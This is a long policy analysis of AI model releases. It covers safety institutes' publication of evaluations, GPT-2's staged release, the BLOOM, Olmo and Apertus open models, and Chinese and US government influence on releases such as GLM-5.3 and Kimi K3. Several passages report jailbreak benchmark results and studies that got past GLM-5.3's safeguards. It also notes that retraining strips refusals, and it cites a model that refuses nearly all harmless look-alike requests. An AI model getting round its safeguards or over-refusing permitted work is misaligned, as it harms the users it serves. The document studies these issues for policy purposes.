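Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. He supported the NSA's involvement, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public tests had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after his letter and the joint report on Kimi K3 six days after that, so either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models.

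The testing process remained largely secret. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was declining to release details of its framework for testing AI models. There are good reasons to classify some results, but they do not justify keeping the whole procedure secret. Officials could withhold every dangerous test question and still explain who chooses the models, how long testing takes, and what happens when a model does badly.

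### What secrecy protects

Attackers probably learned little from CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would help build cyberattacks, since anyone could have discovered this by downloading the model and asking. The finding was useful to companies deciding whether to use the model.

A new method of attack is a harder case. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. This counts against the prediction that institutes would share such findings only in private, although a published account can omit details an attacker would need. Publication can also pressure developers to fix a problem they have known about for months.

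Secrecy also hurts defenders. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model shows a new hacking ability, a hospital can use this published estimate, rather than a guess, to judge how long it has to prepare before criminals can download a similar model.

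Publishing results also lets outsiders question them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment but 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. Chance or a change in the set-up could explain such a small difference.

An institute that has to keep its test questions private could show them to a few outside reviewers in confidence. It could also publish how many completed tests it has kept secret, so the public would know whether an institute that publishes little had done little work or was withholding a lot of it.

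### Foreign and domestic models

CAISI has published far more about foreign models than about American ones. Since its renaming in June 2025, it has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, covering a group of DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST's release list shows no evaluation focused on an American model in that period, though the list may be incomplete. In late 2024, the centre's predecessor and the British institute jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

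The newer reports still use American models as a standard of comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives detailed scores for Mythos Preview, including its ability to build cyberattacks. The centre is therefore willing to publish some sensitive results about American models, at least in reports where they mostly perform better.

The imbalance is partly due to NIST's instruction that the centre assess the systems of rival countries. It is also partly due to most of the Chinese models having open weights, so the centre can access them without an agreement with the developer and has no confidential information to protect.

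Access cannot be the whole explanation, though. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. The British institute has also published critical findings about closed American models. The United States has its own open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma, though these may not have been powerful enough to interest CAISI.

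Britain's record also consists largely of reports on foreign models, though it looks more balanced. By late October 2026, nine posts on the institute's blog named, in their title or summary, a model it had tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Four were about Anthropic's models, three about OpenAI's and two about Chinese models. None was about a model from Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London and is the closest Britain has to a leading domestic AI company. This is only slight evidence of favouritism, since the institute may have tested Google's models and included the findings in its combined results.

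Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clearest exception. Nearly half of the models in its first evaluation and most of those in its second were Chinese, and it named them all. Evidently, a state-backed body can publish unflattering results about companies in its own country. But the laboratory selected models that were already available, so its record does not show how it would handle confidential access to an unreleased model.

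The American evidence therefore gives reason to suspect bias but does not prove it. An American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.2 would provide a better test, because CAISI could evaluate it without the developer's agreement. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 within 31 days of the model's release. If it never published a similar report on the American model, lack of access would no longer be a plausible explanation.

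## Case studies of model releases by universities and open communities

National institutes can test a model, but they rarely have the power to stop its release. University groups and volunteer communities that train their own models usually don't answer to company management either, so their members decide what to publish. They rely heavily on what others in the field have done before, and some of those practices date back to an argument over a company's model.

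### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

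*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the delay before releasing its larger models. OpenAI gave researchers at three universities and a terrorism research centre access to these models to study bias, misuse, and whether people or software could detect the generated text. Staff also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage, but nobody misusing the models. They admitted that this was weak evidence of safety, because governments and skilled criminals do not plan in public forums.

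OpenAI could only delay replication of GPT-2 by withholding the largest version. A student at the Technical University of Munich built his own version and, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish it. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how feasible replication was. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy no longer worked once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions.

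*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release "sparked debate". Many academics objected that they could not check claims about a model they could not run. A later criticism was that early testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose them. The national institutes' voluntary agreements with developers have the same weakness.

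Some academics copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and the University of Washington released GROVER, a model for writing and detecting fake news, in stages. But staged release fails if the withheld version leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

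### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. Conferences have power over academics, whose careers depend on getting papers accepted, but they use that power late, when the research is complete and the paper may already be online.

The official guidance on broader impact statements was short. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes earlier research in which authors were unsure how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow. A close reading of 300 statements found that authors discussed privacy, jobs and the environment, but also efficiency and robustness, which are closer to ordinary technical merits. The statements varied in how specific and certain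 they were.

*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements and recorded where each author worked and for what type of institution. It is one of the few datasets researchers could use to test whether scientists in different research systems describe harm differently.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its separate broader impact statement with a checklist that includes whether the paper discusses possible negative effects. Computational linguistics conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2022. A checklist is easier to enforce than a written statement, but it is also easier to complete without much thought. Neither has much effect on model releases, since a group can put a model online without submitting a paper.

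### Three open models

BLOOM, Olmo and Apertus are among the best-known language models from outside the large companies. The table gives the latest large version of each.

| | BLOOM (2022) | Olmo 3.1 (2025) | Apertus 1.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | French public supercomputing; participants' employers | A private foundation, the US government and Nvidia | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre |
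| Who decided | Working groups of a volunteer community | A non-profit institute | Researchers at two universities and the centre |
| What they released | Weights, code, checkpoints, much of the data | Weights, code, checkpoints, data, training logs | Weights, code, checkpoints, data |
| What they tested | Language tasks; some social bias | Refusals, jailbreaks, bias, hazardous knowledge | Jailbreaks, toxicity, bias, hazardous knowledge |
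| What they withheld | Some training text | No major component | Details of web crawling |
| What the licence forbids | 13 kinds of use | No particular use | Nothing in the licence itself, but a separate use policy applies |

The BigScience community built BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and generates text in 46 languages. Everyone involved was either a volunteer or had an agreement with their employer, according to the documentation reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023). Members of several working groups wrote that documentation together, with a separate page for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).

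BigScience worried about misuse but did not want to restrict who could download the model, so it restricted how people could use it. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the group based its 13 restrictions on its ethical charter and on the model's intended uses and limitations. The banned uses include harassing people, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

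### Olmo

Ai2 released its first Olmo model in February 2024 and Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release covers every stage of development, including the exact training text and a larger pool of 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) from which other groups can make their own selection. The release is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (VentureBeat, *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*).

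Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This figure leaves out most of the earlier experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million.

Ettinger and colleagues ran ten safety benchmarks. The table shows results from three of them, in per cent, and includes the open-weight Qwen 3 and the fully open K2-V2 for comparison.

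| Test | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests (HarmBench) | 73.5 | 89.7 | 67.3 | 99.7 |
| Resists jailbreaks (DoAnythingNow) | 20.2 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Resists jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 25.6 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 99.6 |
| Answers harmless look-alike requests (WildJailbreak) | 99.7 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 5.7 |

Four-fifths of the DoAnythingNow attacks succeeded against the first version of Olmo 3. Version 3.1, which came about three weeks after Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, was much more resistant and only slightly less helpful. K2-V2 has excellent scores in every row except the last, where it refuses almost everything. The models from these two fully open developers differ widely in how cautious they are, so openness does not determine a model's caution.

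Olmo is partly publicly funded. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years, including $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2's main backer is a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Paul Allen, the late co-founder of Microsoft. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team* reports that this foundation now funds individual proposals instead of providing an overall annual budget.

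People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that changes in the funding environment had contributed to a wave of departures from Ai2. At least ten former employees have joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. When the chief executive left in March 2026, the chair of Ai2's board told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". A five-year public grant was evidently not enough to keep the team together. Ai2 has continued to release open research since then, but its newest language models, the Olmicro family, have at most 2.7 billion parameters.

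### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Researchers lead the project, but the first version's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), also lists advisers from a law firm, which fits the team's emphasis on complying with data protection and copyright law. The project's aims go beyond academic research and include a long-term goal of "sovereign AI infrastructure" (CSCS, 2026).

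The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its page for the smaller model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, lists the safety benchmarks but leaves the detailed results to a technical report due "in the coming weeks". That report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October, so anyone could download the weights for more than two months before the full evaluation was published. The delay probably did little harm with a model of this strength, but staged release is meant to work in the opposite order, with the evaluation published before the weights.

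Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) calls the model "fully inspectable". An outside assessment, AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), gave a C for transparency to the summary of training data that European law requires. The summary got full marks for public datasets and data processing, but almost none for data collected from the web, because it mentioned crawlers without giving details. The grade applies only to this document, and someone willing to search the released data could still learn much more than they would from any summary.

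Apertus has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Olmo, plus an acceptable use policy. The policy for version 1.0 (Swiss National AI Institute, 2025) required users to indemnify the two universities against legal claims arising from their own use of the model, and made them responsible for any personal data they processed with it. These terms protect the universities at least as much as the public.

### Why developers follow the norms

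Peers enforce openness mainly by deciding which releases to call open. Ai2 published the whole training process for DR Tulu, an AI system that searches the web and writes reports. But *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count DR Tulu as fully open, because it started from another developer's model whose training data and recipes are not fully available.

The pressure to qualify as fully open favours completeness more than caution, because a group loses the label if it withholds its data but not if its model scores poorly on jailbreak tests. The first Olmo 3 Think model was the strongest fully open reasoning model of its day, yet it resisted only a fifth of the attacks in one test.

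The legal threat behind a licence depends on the licensor's ability to enforce it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading companies it examined in 2023 published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A volunteer community has fewer lawyers than these companies and cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military work, which Meta's licence prohibited. Restrictions may still deter hospitals and established companies, which have reputations to protect.

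Hugging Face lets developers put conditions on downloads. To download Apertus 1.5 there, users must log in, accept the use policy and share an email address. This lets the Swiss team contact them about a fault, but it does not verify their identity or prevent them from passing the files on.

A funder's conditions are probably the strongest of these pressures, because they apply before the work begins. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded their $152 million for open AI infrastructure, so Ai2 could hardly withhold the results. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want open releases, since it sells the chips other groups would use to build on them. The arrangement supports the earlier prediction that disclosure rules matter more than whether the money is public or private.

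These cases are limited evidence that universities are more open than companies. All three projects are well known because they are open, and a university group that kept its model private would not have been included. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) has the same limitation, since it covers 14 open projects. It does show how mixed the field is, with examples that include both Ai2 and AI Singapore, a government-funded programme housed at a university.

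### Does full openness help safety research?

Researchers can do a lot of safety work with weights alone, so the case for full openness depends on studies that needed more than weights. In one such study, Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, and his team examined why a model may recognise a fact stated one way but miss it in reverse. They traced this to how often the names involved appeared in the training data. They needed a model whose training data they could search, and He told Ai2 that Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work.

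A second example concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Ettinger and colleagues describe experiments in which rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right improved test scores as much as real ones. One explanation is that the model's earlier training data included the test questions, so almost any further training would help it produce the answers. A researcher who has the weights but not the training data cannot rule this out. For its own experiments, Ai2 removed material that overlapped with the earlier training data. Alignment researchers need similar checks, because developers also use reinforcement learning to make models behave well, and a method could look effective for the wrong reason.

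Checkpoints help researchers find when a behaviour first appears. Researchers have used checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, to study how models memorise information, which raises privacy and copyright concerns. Olmicro offers 1,707 checkpoints across five newer models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, training the smallest from scratch takes about a day on a single eight-chip machine. This partly answers the worry that only rich laboratories can benefit from open models.

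Ai2 also credits its releases with helping outsiders find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. It chose these examples itself, and most of them concern reliability or basic science rather than dangerous abilities. Results from a small open model also may not hold for a much larger closed one. Still, the studies of training data and checkpoints required more than the model weights. There is good evidence that full openness helps research, but not that it has made the most advanced models safer.

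### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open release is that developers cannot recall a flawed model. Ai2 published a better-defended version of Olmo 3 Think within weeks, but anyone who had downloaded the first version could keep using it. The Swiss team handles requests to delete personal data by improving its filters and releasing new weights, and it advises users to update every six months. Users who don't update keep a copy that still contains the personal data.

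Users who retrain a model can remove its refusals, sometimes by accident, so high scores for refusing harmful requests offer limited reassurance. Testing for dangerous knowledge is a better guide to the risk. The WMDP benchmark does this with multiple-choice questions on information that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Defenders of full openness reply that these models are less capable than the leading models. Based on error rates reported by Ettinger and colleagues, the small Olmo 3 Instruct model answered about 55% of the questions on the WMDP benchmark correctly, and the first small Apertus model about 52%. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 3 model, whose weights were already public, answered 64% correctly, so someone looking for dangerous help would have had little reason to choose Olmo or Apertus.

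The reply is strongest when it compares a new release with the best model attackers can already download, rather than with closed models. But if companies stopped publishing model weights, a fully open model might become the strongest one available for download, even without improving much. A specialised model could also lead in one dangerous field while lagging in everything else.

Developers of fully open models disagree about whether to compete with frontier models. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project "is not about competing with frontier models". But the Interconnects post *Olmo 3*, by a member of the Olmo team, argues that fully open models must compete on performance and not merely replicate models that are 6 to 12 months old. The more the Olmo team succeeds, the less its defenders can rely on the gap between its models and the frontier. For now, limited funding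 makes that gap hard to close, as the departures from Ai2 suggest.

### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* proposes replacing the choice between open and closed release with a series of steps. A developer would first test what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, then present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that release would be safe enough. Most current models could probably stay fully open. A model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases share genetic records. Others could experiment with it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. If no form of open release were safe, the weights would stay private.

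The proposal questions whether projects should release everything, because publishing data and code along with the weights can help attackers retrain a model. It also criticises community projects such as EleutherAI's for typically lacking formal release rules. But it acknowledges that nobody knows which parts of a release add the most risk, and calls for funders to pay for research on that question. The answer matters a great deal to projects like Olmo, because if the danger lies almost entirely in the weights, withholding the data would damage research for little gain in safety.

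Graded openness also needs wide agreement to work. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it might help with weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. A university that held back a model in those circumstances would mostly inconvenience other researchers. Safety institutes could set a common threshold, but the proposal acknowledges that their priorities differ.

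Even if everyone agrees to vetting, it could exclude newcomers if access depends on an established record. An Oxford researcher like He would probably pass, while a student without a well-known university might not. Newcomers did most of the additional research once engineered mice became easier to get. Vetting would do less damage if it were based on people's identity and security arrangements rather than how much they had published.

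## Case studies of model releases steered by governments

The team behind Apertus could decide when to publish its model. Companies with more capable models had less freedom in 2026, when the Chinese and American governments began to influence what their leading developers released and when. Officials sometimes used the law and sometimes made informal requests. Developers also held models back on their own initiative, so it takes care to work out who was responsible for each decision.

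### Why Chinese policy favours open weights

Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China's open-weight policy is largely a response to scarce computing power. Open weights seem a poor fit for a government that values control, since nobody can recall them, but they let developers elsewhere improve Chinese models on their own chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. America's four biggest technology companies put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents.

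Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Part of Nvidia's lead comes from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Once a model's weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese firms can tune their own chips and software to run it well. They are still far behind Nvidia. Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Another aim is influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which mainly offers them access to models. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. The Chinese government also wants its own agencies, banks and armed forces to be able to run models offline, so that no foreign supplier can cut them off.

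Some of these aims don't require publishing a model's weights, since a company could give them privately to Huawei or the army. Winning users abroad and drawing on foreign developers better explain why a company would let anyone download its model, and both depend on foreigners continuing to trust Chinese releases.

President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The phrase Xi used for openness dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, so his use of it is weak evidence of a new commitment to open weights.

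### Companies with their own reasons

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. According to Li Zixuan, a product director there, the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the company's leaders that publishing weights could make them famous and still bring in money from paid services. Li also said, in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite, that Americans would not trust an online service from a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market.

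Webster adds that publicity helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Chip shortages are another reason to publish a model's weights. A company that needs its chips to train the next model has few left to serve customers, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for those customers.

Chinese companies have made different choices about releasing their models, despite being under the same government. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only as an online service, then published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.8 model and asked outside companies that host it for a share of their revenue. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who were more concerned about income from the online service. Webster thinks the decision on Qwen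 3.6 was most likely a business one, since Alibaba has a large cloud division that needs customers.

State policy therefore made open release attractive without requiring it. This fits the earlier finding that Chinese open-weight developers benefited more from good general conditions than from direct subsidies.

### The ministry's talks and Kimi K3

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that the options included barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

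OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which relies on two unnamed people involved in the discussions, describes a narrower plan. Foreigners could no longer download some weights but could still use the models online. The officials reportedly wanted to keep Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and its best start-ups. This industrial aim would justify restricting even a safe model. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and adoption abroad.

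Moonshot AI, which was not among the three companies named, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it among the largest open-weight models, and it immediately ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July.

Webster points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the upload, and infers that officials did not consider Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, but officials may also not yet have been ready to act. They published draft controls less than three months later.

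Webster gives several reasons for their tolerance. China watches its internet so closely that even a dissident with a powerful model would struggle to reach many people unnoticed. Chinese models are also about six months behind the best American ones, so any new kind of danger will probably appear in the United States first, which would give Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases. He expects the government to intervene only when it cannot reduce a risk by other means, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

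A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang a simpler reason: few people have enough computing power to run these models on a threatening scale, and the US government, which does, already has access to better ones. This argument is fair for the largest attacks but less convincing for ordinary crime, because attackers can rent computers, and volunteers soon make compressed versions of popular models that need less memory.

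Kimi K3 was also weaker at hacking than one might expect from its coding scores. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks, the American and British institutes found that it did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

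### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, customers could use the model through Z.ai's service, and selected security partners tested it in controlled settings. The weights came out on the evening of 28 August, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

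The table gives Z.ai's own test results, in per cent, for three open-weight models. CyberGym measures how well a model finds security flaws.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 16 June | 27 July | 28 August |
| Parameters | 753 billion | 2.8 trillion | 753 billion |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 |

These scores are reasonably trustworthy, since CAISI's own test measured 32% for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% and 76.5% on the two benchmarks, so GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them.

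GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. Z.ai deliberately trained it to find security flaws, but reports in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model, that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than expected. Z.ai's choice of training therefore partly caused the danger that led to the delay, even if the company did not intend the full effect.

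*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai that had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. The researcher took this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Moonshot had also waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, three days less than Z.ai. Z.ai differed in citing safety as the reason and using the time for safety testing, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

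Z.ai worked on trials with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This helps defenders, provided the software's maintainers can fix the flaws quickly enough. If maintainers had learned of all the flaws on launch day, they would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights were released.

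These trials show what the model can do for a friendly user but give little information about whether it would refuse a hostile one. Z.ai described three kinds of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 reports many capability scores but no results from the two-week safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation changed anything.

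In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and check the results. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out and too late to affect the release.

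Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This covers the big cloud companies, which have security departments and reputations to protect, but not small criminal groups. The earlier GLM-5.2 had the standard open-source MIT licence, which has no such condition.

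People disagree about whether releasing the weights was a mistake. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with skills like these would probably speed up attacks, and researchers at the security firm Dream had just found open-source AI agents used in an attack on Taiwan's government. But open models can also help defenders, who sometimes need to ask the same questions as attackers and can't always wait for a company's approval. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

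### The October export controls

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including core techniques for large language models, AI agents, computing clusters and chip design. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the exemptions, which are at least as important as the list.

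| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a model through an app, website or programming interface | Not controlled |
| Shares technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source for the first time | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
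| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Controlled |
| Exports AI that generates malicious code | Banned |

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by China's state broadcaster, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson gave safety as one reason for the export controls, saying that criminals or other hostile groups could use malicious-code AI to attack critical infrastructure. The controls were also meant to help keep AI under human control. The spokesperson said the ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand and would remove technologies from the list as they became outdated. Automatic licences would let most eligible exports go ahead as soon as the company declared them.

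Some Chinese scholars had wanted much stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels in May, according to Cheung and Wang. Basic models would need only a filing, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and companies would generally keep technology central to national security closed. Huang Li went further and called for a ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. GLM-5.3 would clearly have fallen under Huang's ban. Under the October draft, AI that helps find security flaws is only restricted, so a company could probably still publish it with an automatic licence.

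The draft's effect on a general-purpose model would depend largely on how officials classify it. GLM-5.3 finds flaws, which the draft would restrict, and it also writes working attacks, which comes close to the malicious-code technology the draft would ban. Z.ai could expect quick approval to publish a similar model if officials classified it as restricted technology, but could not publish it at all if they classified it as banned.

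### Trying the draft on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would fall outside the controls, regardless of their size, because their developers published the weights before the draft appeared. But the exemption covers only what is already public. If Moonshot sold a foreign company the unpublished training methods behind Kimi K3, the sale could still count as a controlled export.

According to 央视新闻, the draft sets specific technical thresholds for most of the listed technologies. These thresholds matter for unpublished models. If, for illustration, one of them were a limit of one trillion parameters, an unpublished model the size of Kimi K3 would be nearly three times the limit, while one the size of GLM-5.2 would be about a quarter below it.

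A size limit like that would be a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 is exactly as large as GLM-5.2 but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. It also did much better than Kimi K3, which is nearly four times its size. A limit based on performance would catch some smaller models. Bansal reports in *First Look* that GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena WebDev, a public coding leaderboard, so a rule covering the ten highest-ranked models could have included it when it came out. But a model's rank falls as competitors improve, even though the model is no less dangerous. A rule based on rank would therefore suit a government that wants to protect its most advanced technology more than one worried about misuse.

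The draft also treats a private deal more strictly than publication. A company needs permission to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but may qualify for an automatic licence if it releases the same model to everyone. On safety grounds, publication should face the stricter rule, because a contract can bind the bank but not the public. The draft's approach makes more sense as industrial policy, since a private deal could give valuable know-how to a single foreign competitor, while open release brings Chinese technology millions of users and outside help with improving it.

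### Registration within a week

The draft came with an interim rule that took effect the same day. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This also applies to exports that have already begun. According to the ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), companies mainly have to report the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price.

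The notice does not list safety tests among that information. The form therefore records what leaves the country and who receives it, but gives officials little basis for judging whether a model is dangerous. It also works poorly for open releases, because a company that publishes weights can't name everyone who receives them.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. English-language reports such as AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval, which implies that officials could have refused after looking at the models. Chinese reports used the weaker word "registration". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners had long been using DeepSeek's models, so the announcement did not open a closed market.

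MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has yet to release, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. If a company can register a model before it is finished, the registration can't depend on tests of the final version. The founder of an AI start-up told 财联社 that smaller companies used to have to guess what the rules allowed, and often held back from foreign business to be safe. By removing that guesswork, a compulsory form could lead to more open releases from these companies.

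The public comment period closed on 15 November. No final list appears to have followed by early December, so companies presumably still have to register. The ministry could change the thresholds or drop the automatic licences. Either change would affect releases much more than the registration form has so far.

### American pressure on closed models

The US executive order of 2 June set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It also called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it does not create a licensing requirement.

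On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

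Before the government stepped in, Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model only to organisations it trusted to defend important software, and later made a less capable version for the public. Webster notes that these precautions did not prevent a "somewhat confused" government effort to control access.

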